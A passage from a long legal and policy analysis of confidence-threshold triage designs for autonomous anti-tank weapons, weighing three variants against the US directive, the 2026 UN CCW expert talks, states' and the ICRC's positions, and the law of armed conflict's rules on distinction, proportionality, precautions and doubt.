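A defender of the design would first argue that the commander has already decided how, when, where and why to use force. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, takes this view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published the principles without adopting them as its own position.

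Under these principles, a weapon meets the standard if it selects and attacks a target as part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Supervision after that decision is optional, but people remain responsible throughout. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and the military must investigate every unintended engagement against noncombatants.

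Work's best example is a bomb dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition selects its own vehicle. The munitions attack within seconds, so requiring a person to approve each attack would take 40 operators. The comparison with the valley is imperfect because an operator has already selected the group of vehicles, whereas nobody had seen the five tanks when the commander gave the order.

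Work also warns that requiring constant supervision could lead commanders to use less precise weapons. Without the triage system, this commander might shell the valley, which could be worse for the family in the farmhouse.

Testing is the next part of the defense. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings argues for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People making targeting decisions under time pressure often have poor information and make mistakes. In 1994, US F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard.

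Cummings thinks the most meaningful control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. A person certifies that the target is legitimate, and rigorous tests must show that the weapon does better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon passed that test for moving targets, Cummings thinks militaries would be obliged to use it. In 2019, Cummings believed that the machine learning of the time was nowhere near passing, but the test applies equally to newer systems.

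Triage also seems to use the operator well. Working alone with a cutoff of 0.95, the machine would have fired at friendly troops but not at the tank, which it identified with a confidence of only 0.62. Under triage, the operator can recognize the tank and approve an attack.

The directive also does not require a weapon to avoid all risk by never firing. A commander could reasonably accept that 2 in 100 engagements will hit something other than a tank if the alternative is losing the bridge. Human decisions carry risks too. Work cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties from US action to misidentification, mostly by human operators.

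### What a correct identification leaves out

The same analysis also supports the opposing argument. If misidentification caused about half of those casualties, better recognition alone would probably not have prevented the rest.

A confidence score estimates what an object is. The decision to attack also depends on what the object is doing, who is near it and whether destroying it now would help the mission. A system could give a tank the same high score if it were parked outside a farmhouse with a family inside, or if its crew were surrendering. It could also correctly identify an abandoned tank, but destroying that tank would waste a munition without helping the mission.

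Suppose the machine engages 100 confident detections under orders like this one, of which 2 are not tanks and 10 are tanks that the commander would have spared after seeing the situation. Then 12 of the 100 engagements go against the commander's wishes, but a test of identification would reveal only 2 of them. If a confidence threshold of 0.99 cut misidentifications to 1 in 200 and left the mix of situations unchanged, about 11 in 100 engagements would still go against the commander's wishes.

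The score could even direct the operator's attention to the wrong cases. Software may easily recognize an abandoned tank sitting in an open field, while a crew that is fighting has good reason to hide. In the valley, the operator gets the tank that is hard to identify but easy to decide about once identified, and the machine makes the three hard decisions about force. A developer could use field exercises to measure how common this pattern is.

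The directive supports this objection. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". An attack on the tank beside the farmhouse could count as unintended even though the identification was correct. A developer who reports only misidentifications leaves out part of what the directive requires the design to minimize.

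Cummings's proposal has the same implication. It requires a weapon to be better than people at identifying targets, responding to unexpected events and following the rules of engagement, but a table of scores and outcomes covers only identification.

In DiNapoli's example, an autonomous drone follows a group of enemy fighters out of a crowded street. It fires when fewer civilians are nearby and kills several civilians, although the group would have reached an empty clearing one block later. DiNapoli regards the strike as lawful but doubts that a person would have fired so soon. The example is not conclusive, since someone could program the drone to wait for the clearing, and a frightened person might not wait. But a score for "enemy fighter" would give the drone no basis for choosing one block over the next.

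Software could also check for these things, for example by holding fire near buildings or when people are standing beside a tank. Such checks would help, and the commander could have put the farmhouse off limits from the start. But each check has its own errors, which testers would have to measure separately, and it works only in situations that someone anticipated.

### When a decision in advance counts

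Orders given in advance can still involve real judgment if the person giving them understands what the threshold means and can foresee the conditions in which the weapon will use it.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, calls human control meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. How much the person needs to understand depends on the job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but needs to know how to operate the weapon. Likewise, a commander does not need to know how a neural network computes a score of 0.95, but does need to know what that score predicts in this valley.

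In the earlier example where only 1 vehicle in 50 was hostile, 72 of every 100 vehicles scoring 0.95 were harmless. A commander who thought only 5 were harmless would have approved a much lower risk than the unit was taking. The written order would be the same either way, so a reviewer has to ask what the commander believed.

Foresight is harder to establish. Two US weapons that Work describes show how much it depends on the setting. CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine that lay in deep water and launched a torpedo at hostile submarines. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the sea, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. This setting was about as predictable as a battlefield can be, though the directive does not cover mines.

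The other weapon, LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. Developers tested it successfully, but the military never fielded it because leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions.

What a commander foresees can also go out of date quickly. A hypothetical case in Just Security has a brigade send a drone swarm after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunted for them one by one, its attacks would arguably no longer rest on the human judgment behind the original order. In the valley, the photographs were already five hours old when the commander gave the order, and the family had been there for two hours. A new photograph might have shown them.

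DiNapoli thinks people can exercise control by designing and testing a system, by operating it and by supervising it, and that less involvement in one requires more in the others. Variant A could therefore be acceptable with very thorough testing and close supervision, and DiNapoli does not insist that a person be able to stop each attack. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its explicit standard for targeting, including for software that only proposes targets. The United States has repeatedly rejected the term, but DiNapoli argues that its practice already comes close to that standard.

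DiNapoli also argues that people must be involved in war so that one side recognizes the other's humanity. A programmer who finished work two years ago cannot recognize anything about the crew with their hands raised. The definition therefore seems to permit some versions of variant A that DiNapoli's own reason for human involvement would rule out.

A more practical test is whether a commander can take responsibility for an attack. After the mistaken shooting in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A commander who uses variant A should be able to do the same for an attack on a target that no person saw. The commander can do so honestly only after learning roughly how often such attacks would go wrong, and in what ways.

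### Giving the machine an intent instead of a threshold

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a looser arrangement based on mission command, a leadership style in which the commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. A capable machine would act as a subordinate within limits that testers had certified. The researchers argue that constant human control wastes the machine's speed and depends on communications that an enemy can disrupt.

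In their example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has ordered it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves.

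This behavior is sensible for an ambulance. In the valley, the equivalent would be a drone that loses its radio link, identifies a tank with 0.91 confidence and attacks it because the commander wanted to hold the bridge. Later approval could not undo the attack. If the threshold counts as one of the drone's operational constraints, the directive requires the drone to stop or ask an operator.

The idea might still improve a triage system if the machine could use its initiative only to hold fire. The commander's purpose was to stop an attack on the bridge, and an abandoned tank is not part of that attack. Software that accounted for this purpose could spare the tank despite its score of 0.96. But the commander would have to express the purpose in a form the software could process, and Hepworth and colleagues describe shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem.

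### What a reviewer would need to see

Variant A is hard to defend in the valley. It attacks all four confident tanks, three of which the commander would probably have spared. Before accepting it, a reviewer would need to see:

- a written order giving the purpose, area, hours, target type, threshold and maximum number of attacks
- the commander's own estimate of how many attacks in 100 would go wrong, for comparison with the test results
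- recent evidence about civilians and about abandoned or surrendering tanks, with a time after which the commander must renew it
- tests in which the software identified a tank correctly but the right response was to hold fire
- a working way to call off the attacks if the situation changes.

A developer might be able to supply all of this for enemy warships far from commercial shipping, but it would be much harder for a valley with farmhouses. None of the US statements sets a minimum level of judgment, so senior officials could approve variant A even for the valley without clearly contradicting the directive's text. A reviewer who disagrees should point to the missing evidence rather than claim that the directive forbids the design.

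For variant B, the reviewer needs to know whether operators veto attacks on real tanks that they ought to spare. If operators have 20 seconds for each veto, they could notice the raised hands when alerts come one at a time, but they have only five seconds per alert when all four arrive together. Testers should measure how often operators veto these attacks at different alert rates. If operators stop eight in ten when alerts come singly but only three in ten when four come at once, officials could limit how many alerts may run at once and make the system hold fire on the rest. If operators rarely veto these attacks at any alert rate, the reviewer should judge variant B by the commander's advance order alone, as with variant A.

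Variant C lets a person decide on each attack when the facts are available, so less depends on the commander's foresight. But DiNapoli points out that someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on also counts as a human in the loop. The Department of Defense requires an interface that lets operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". A screen that shows only a box around the tank would hide the farmhouse from the operator.

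The reviewer should look for evidence that operators get a wide view of the scene, recent footage of the target's movements and the time of the last check for civilians, and that they have enough time to use this information. Tests should again include real tanks that operators ought to spare. An operator who approves a strike on a tank identified with 0.98 confidence while its crew is surrendering has checked the identification but has not exercised judgment about force.

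Under Variant C, the operator also spends the least time on the highest-scoring detections. That may be reasonable for catching misidentifications, but it is a poor way to divide time when deciding whether to attack. A better design would require a longer look, whatever the score, whenever people or buildings are close, the tank is not moving, or the last reconnaissance is hours old. With a fresh photograph of the valley, the operator would then spend the most time on the farmhouse, the surrendering crew and the abandoned tank, and could quickly approve an attack on the tank driving toward the bridge.

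## Judging the design against UN positions and the law of armed conflict

US policy leaves officials room to approve even variant A in a valley with farmhouses. Nothing that states agreed at the United Nations in 2026 clearly forbids triage, and none of it is binding. The law of armed conflict is binding, and it doesn't forbid triage either. But it imposes duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a high confidence score helps them meet only a small part of those duties.

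### What the experts adopted in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of its protocols restricts one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Since 2017 its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

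From 2024 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" throughout the talks. The last version is dated June 5, 2026 in the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A draft report followed in July, and the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on September 4. A reviewer should cite the final report rather than the drafts, because delegations made many changes in the final week.

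The report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". States had argued about such a description for years. Variants A and B fit the report's description because neither needs an operator's approval to engage confident detections.

Variant C normally falls outside the description because the weapon waits for a person's approval. But the description depends on what a system can do. According to a machine-generated UN transcript of the final session, the chair said that a system's intended purpose does not matter. A weapon designed to run only as variant C but able to run as variant B could therefore be semi-autonomous under the US directive and still count as a LAWS in Geneva.

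The chair also said that when planners approve an attack on a particular formation in advance, a weapon sent against it may fall outside the description of a LAWS, but if they name only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, it remains a LAWS. A commander who orders attacks on one model of tank identified with confidence above 0.95 has named only a class, so the weapon would remain a LAWS. The UN description and the US directive are consistent on this point.

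The UN description may reach further than the directive in another respect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted wording covers components "operating together". Sari thinks this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, separate software checks it and a third unit attacks. A contractor would then find it harder to argue that software that only passes a scored list to a strike unit is not part of a weapon. Sari is unsure whether states intended this, because it could also oblige them to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

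### What the drafts said about human control

An earlier draft, the December 18, 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, contained several measures that bear directly on triage. The table quotes them and shows what a developer would need to meet each one.

| Subject | Wording of the December 2025 draft | What a triage design would need |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A person who has assessed the legal effects of letting the machine select and engage |
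| Limits on use | Limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" | A cap on automatic engagements as well as on area and hours |
| Ability to intervene | Weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or that disable themselves | A working stop command, or a timer that ends the mission |
| Automation bias | Measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Tests of how often operators accept wrong proposals |

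The draft's list of limits does not include a score threshold. A developer could offer one as an additional limit, but a threshold of 0.99 does not cap the number of engagements, which depends on how many objects score above it.

The measure on intervention is also weaker than it may look, because a weapon that shuts itself down after two hours could satisfy it. The draft would therefore not have required the veto in variant B. The measure on automation bias matters most for variant C, which depends entirely on whether people really check the machine's proposals.

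The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had some of these safeguards removed on the last day of the talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) says one was a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a fuller summary of the Post's story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the deletions included requirements for weapons to work in "predictable" and "reliable" ways and for users to consider ethics. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

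The deleted rule on human review would have been the most important one for triage. If it meant that a person had to review each target before each strike, it would have ruled out variants A and B for confident detections. A reviewer should not cite it as an international standard. But its removal doesn't mean states agreed that such review is unnecessary, because those that wanted the rule gave it up to get a report adopted.

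The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records how delegates described what remained. The United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". Italy said that people exercise such control "directly or indirectly", which could cover a commander who sets the limits in advance and never sees the target. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. France listed subjects that still needed work, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. A system that adjusts its deferral thresholds to the task load would raise both issues.

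### What is agreed and what binds anyone

States agree that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They also agree that complying with the law requires some control and human judgment, but they disagree about how much, at what stage, and whether new law is needed to secure it.

The September report creates no legal duties. Türkiye said so before joining the consensus. In its view, the paragraphs that use the word "must" only restate obligations each state already has, and the references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. Other states might read the report more broadly, but they can't use it to bind Türkiye or any other state.

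The next chance to start negotiating a treaty came at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21. Opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a negotiating mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether to make it binding.

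Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who works for an organization that wants a treaty, calls the result a setback. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". Both descriptions fit, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any of them can still veto a binding one.

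Support for a treaty is broad, but the published counts measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that, according to JURIST, are only open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts states willing to start from the group's text. A UN resolution won 163 votes on October 29 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but a vote for a resolution commits a state to much less than a treaty would.

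### How each position treats the three variants

Some governments, including the United States, accept control that people exercise in advance. At the November conference, the United States favored voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which it says could mean real-time supervision or control through parameters people set beforehand. Either government could accept variant A in a simple enough setting, such as the open sea, and reject it in a town.

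Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. It also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. India supports the agreed elements but warns against stigmatizing the technology, and it wants states to compare their practice in further discussions. Neither position includes a test that any of the three variants would fail.

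China supports developing new rules, but its published definition of what to ban is very narrow. A 2022 Chinese working paper describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control for the entire task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding a stop command would be enough to exclude variant A from the ban.

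Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty generally want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft's main ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Variant A would fail that test in the valley, where the commander did not know about the family in the farmhouse. The same weapon might pass if used against warships far from other traffic.

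The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, is more specific. In August its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of people or uses a target profile representing people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, renewed the call for the ban on December 3, after the conference had failed to take it up.

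For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be carrying schoolchildren today, but a tank's military character does not change. This limit suits ATR quite well, since it restricts the machine to objects it can recognize by their shape. The ICRC's 2021 position would also limit the area, duration and scale of use, keep these weapons away from civilians, and require people to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

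In the valley, all five objects are military by nature, so the limit on target types would exclude none of them. The proposed ban on targeting people wouldn't clearly protect the surrendering crew either, because the weapon's target profile is the tank, not the men standing beside it. The rule about keeping away from civilians would give more protection, but only if someone knew about the farmhouse.

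Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, asks for the most human control. His *Staying in the Loop* (2016) sets out five levels, from most control to least. At the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a person chooses from targets that software suggests. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, no person is involved.

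Variant C is at the third level, variant B at the fourth and variant A at the fifth. Sharkey rejects the fourth and fifth levels and considers the third unsafe because of automation bias. The experiments described earlier partly support this concern, although West Point cadets resisted wrong advice most of the time. To satisfy Sharkey, variant C would need to give operators a full view of the area and enough time to consider what the target is, why it matters and whom the attack might hurt. An operator who did this for every detection would gain little from triage, because the design saves time by spending less of it on high-confidence detections.

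| Position | Variant A, against tanks | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom | Acceptable in some settings | Acceptable in more settings, if the veto works | Acceptable |
| Russia, India | No stated test excludes it | No stated test excludes it | No stated test excludes it |
| China | Acceptable if people can stop it | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Treaty supporters | Only if users can foresee and limit the effects | The same | Mostly outside the proposed bans |
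| ICRC | Only away from civilians and under supervision | The same | Not autonomous if each approval is real |
| Sharkey | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable only with real deliberation |

### The reported understanding with China

In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but did not include the specific point about military decisions.

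A reviewer can't do much with this, because "involved" could describe either the operator who approves each attack in variant C or the commander who switches on variant A. The understanding was also oral, and only one side has described it, so there is no text to check a weapon against. The two governments were more precise in November 2024, when both published statements that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If they later publish a similar statement about other weapons, the wording would deserve close attention, particularly whether it refers to each attack or to military decisions in general.

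### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined. But customary law binds every state and contains the same basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions, though states disagree about some details.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. ATR can help assess the object's contribution, but it is little help in assessing the advantage of destroying it. Destroying the abandoned tank, for example, may offer no such advantage unless the enemy can recover it.

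The law also protects soldiers who surrender. Once the crew of the second tank have clearly raised their hands, nobody may attack them. The tank remains military equipment, and a commander might lawfully destroy it after the crew have moved away, but a machine that looks only for tanks cannot tell whether they have.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For the tank beside the farmhouse, someone has to estimate the danger to the family and weigh it against the value of destroying that tank. That value changes during the battle. If the machine has already destroyed three of the four tanks that threatened a bridge, the last one may matter much less, or more if it is about to cross. A confidence score of 0.99 would be the same in both cases because it doesn't measure the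 military value of destroying the tank.

A commander can make part of this judgment beforehand, for example by setting the machine to hold fire within 300 meters of any building. That would protect the family, but it would also prevent the machine from firing on enemy tanks parked near an empty barn. A person who sees the scene can sometimes tell a barn from a home.

Article 57 sets out steps for applying these principles. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

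These steps fit the three variants differently. In variant C, the operator decides on the attack and can verify the target shortly before it. In variant A, the commander bears the whole duty and has to perform it hours before the attack. The duty to cancel is a particular problem, because a change can become apparent only if a person, or a sensor the designers included, can detect it. Variant B keeps a person involved at that stage, but that person needs a view of the scene and time to act on it.

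"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a person need not always check every target. If thirty missiles approach a ship, a person cannot feasibly verify each one, and letting the machine handle the clear cases may be the best precaution available. The same setting is much harder to defend when the operator has time to spare. Suppose an operator can decide ten cases in two minutes but receives only two, while the machine engages three others on its own at 0.93 confidence. The operator could have checked all five in that time, so the commander will struggle to show that everything feasible was done.

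A fixed upper threshold therefore fits the law poorly. A system that refers more cases when operators are free would fit it better, provided it uses their available time fully instead of referring a case only when a formula predicts that doing so would reduce the total harm from errors.

The German Bundestag's research service takes a compatible view of the law in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). It finds that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in principle. Its criteria for effective control are understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and responsibility that can be traced to someone. A calibrated score contributes to the first two, and the operator in variant C contributes mainly to the others.

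### The rule on doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. This presumption would not cover something that looks like a tank, but it could cover a farmhouse that might be hiding a command post.

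States interpret the rule differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after assessing the available information, and that the rule does not override commanders' duty to protect their troops. The US *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A reviewer should check that this passage is still in force.

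The US wording leaves more room for argument about a confident score. A developer could argue, with some justification, that 0.96 for "tank" is information indicating a military objective, so the presumption no longer applies. But the manual refers to the available information as a whole, and the score is one item in it.

### Whether a low score is the same as doubt

Triage is a sensible way to apply the doubt rule to doubtful cases, provided the system holds fire until a person decides. A detection scoring 0.62, for example, goes to a person, and nobody attacks while the doubt lasts. A low score is a good reason to doubt, and a commander who ignored one would have trouble explaining why.

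The design is flawed if it also treats a high score as proof that no doubt exists. The law sets no percentage at which doubt begins or ends. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss argue that no fixed percentage could work, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation. They ask what a reasonable attacker would do in the same circumstances, given the target's military value and the harm a mistake would cause.

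Suppose two objects each score 0.90. One is a drone ten seconds away from a ship with 200 sailors, and the other is a truck parked beside a market, which a surveillance aircraft can watch for another hour. A reasonable commander would probably fire at the drone and wait before attacking the truck. A machine with a single threshold of 0.90 would attack both, and with a threshold of 0.95 it would refer both to an operator.

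This can make the law stricter for machines than for soldiers. The British declaration allows for the risk that a soldier who hesitates may die, but waiting for a better look usually puts only the drone at risk. Unless friendly troops are in danger, there is less excuse for attacking despite doubt, so a threshold derived from the decisions of soldiers under fire would be too low.

Doubt in the legal sense also depends on everything the attacker knows or could feasibly find out, not just what the sensor recorded. Suppose a truck scores 0.95 as a military vehicle, which means odds of 19 to 1 that it is military. An aid group has reported a convoy of civilian trucks on that road, and such a report is ten times as likely if the truck is civilian. If the score and the report are independent pieces of evidence, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66 percent. A person who has read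 the report should seriously doubt that the truck is military, but the software would still score it 0.95 because the report was not part of its input.

The comparison fails most clearly for people. Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing or which group they belong to, and a camera may not record either. A score for "person with a rifle" doesn't distinguish a fighter from a farmer guarding livestock. Ratings of people based on phone records and contacts, like Lavender's in Gaza, rely on even less direct evidence.

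The score may also be badly calibrated for the place where the unit uses the system. A commander who knows that nobody has tested the system on local trucks has the same reason to doubt every truck it finds, whatever the score.

A fair argument for recording scores is that soldiers also act on probabilities without admitting it, and a stated number at least lets others check the decision. If a unit attacks 200 objects with an average calibrated score of 0.97, its commander can expect about six mistakes and has to justify that expectation, whereas a soldier who is "pretty sure" each time never has to consider the total. But making the risk visible doesn't show that it was reasonable in each case, and the law requires each attack to be judged on its own facts.

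A low score would work better as one of several triggers for human review, alongside those already suggested for the valley and any disagreement from another source. A high score alone would then never exempt a case from the operator's review.

### Whether machines could comply better than soldiers

Heller, the international lawyer cited earlier on Russian and Ukrainian drones, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion at the right moments. Decades of psychology research suggest that people in combat see what they expect to see, and that fear, anger and exhaustion distort their decisions. Heller concludes that machines may come to comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do.

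US crews shot down the airliner and the army helicopters by mistake, which supports this view. A machine would not have been frightened and could have held fire at no risk to itself. If a weapon reliably harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same situations, more civilians would die if a human had to make the decision, and anyone who opposes variant A on principle has to accept those deaths.

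One answer is that Heller's case depends on performance that developers haven't yet demonstrated. Recognition software still often fails in new conditions. Complying with the law also involves recognizing surrender, estimating harm to civilians and judging military advantage, and there is much less evidence that software can do these things. Heller's argument is partly a forecast, so it doesn't establish that a particular weapon complies now, though present failures don't rule out a future weapon that does.

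Errors may also spread differently among drones than among soldiers. If a frightened soldier makes a mistake, the soldier in the next vehicle may not repeat it, but a thousand drones with the same software could all mistake the same civilian truck for a missile carrier on the same day. A machine with a lower average error rate might therefore still cause a worse disaster before anyone noticed. On the other hand, a developer can correct a fault in all thousand drones, which nobody can do with soldiers.

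In variant A, the people who choose the training images, set the threshold and write the order still have biases, and they know less about the scene than someone watching it. But they are usually calmer and have more time, and Heller's argument gives some reason to value that.

Other critics would reject variant A even if it made fewer mistakes, because they think it is an insult to human dignity to kill someone when no person has considered that death. Heller replies that soldiers often kill people they never see, for example with artillery, and that few of them deliberate about each death. This is a strong reply to the claim that variant A would be uniquely inhuman, but a weaker one to someone like Sharkey, who could accept the comparison and conclude that militaries should also deliberate more when they use artillery.

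The usual alternative to variant A is variant C, which has the same software and a person who can refuse, so triage should be compared with that rather than with an unaided soldier. Testers could run both variants in the same exercises, with surrendering crews, occupied houses and civilian trucks, and have lawyers judge afterward which attacks were unlawful. If operators stopped many unlawful attacks and seldom blocked lawful ones, the duty to take feasible precautions would be a strong reason not to remove them. If they stopped almost none, even with a good view and enough time, Heller's argument would be at its strongest, and a military would need a reason other than civilian protection to keep them.
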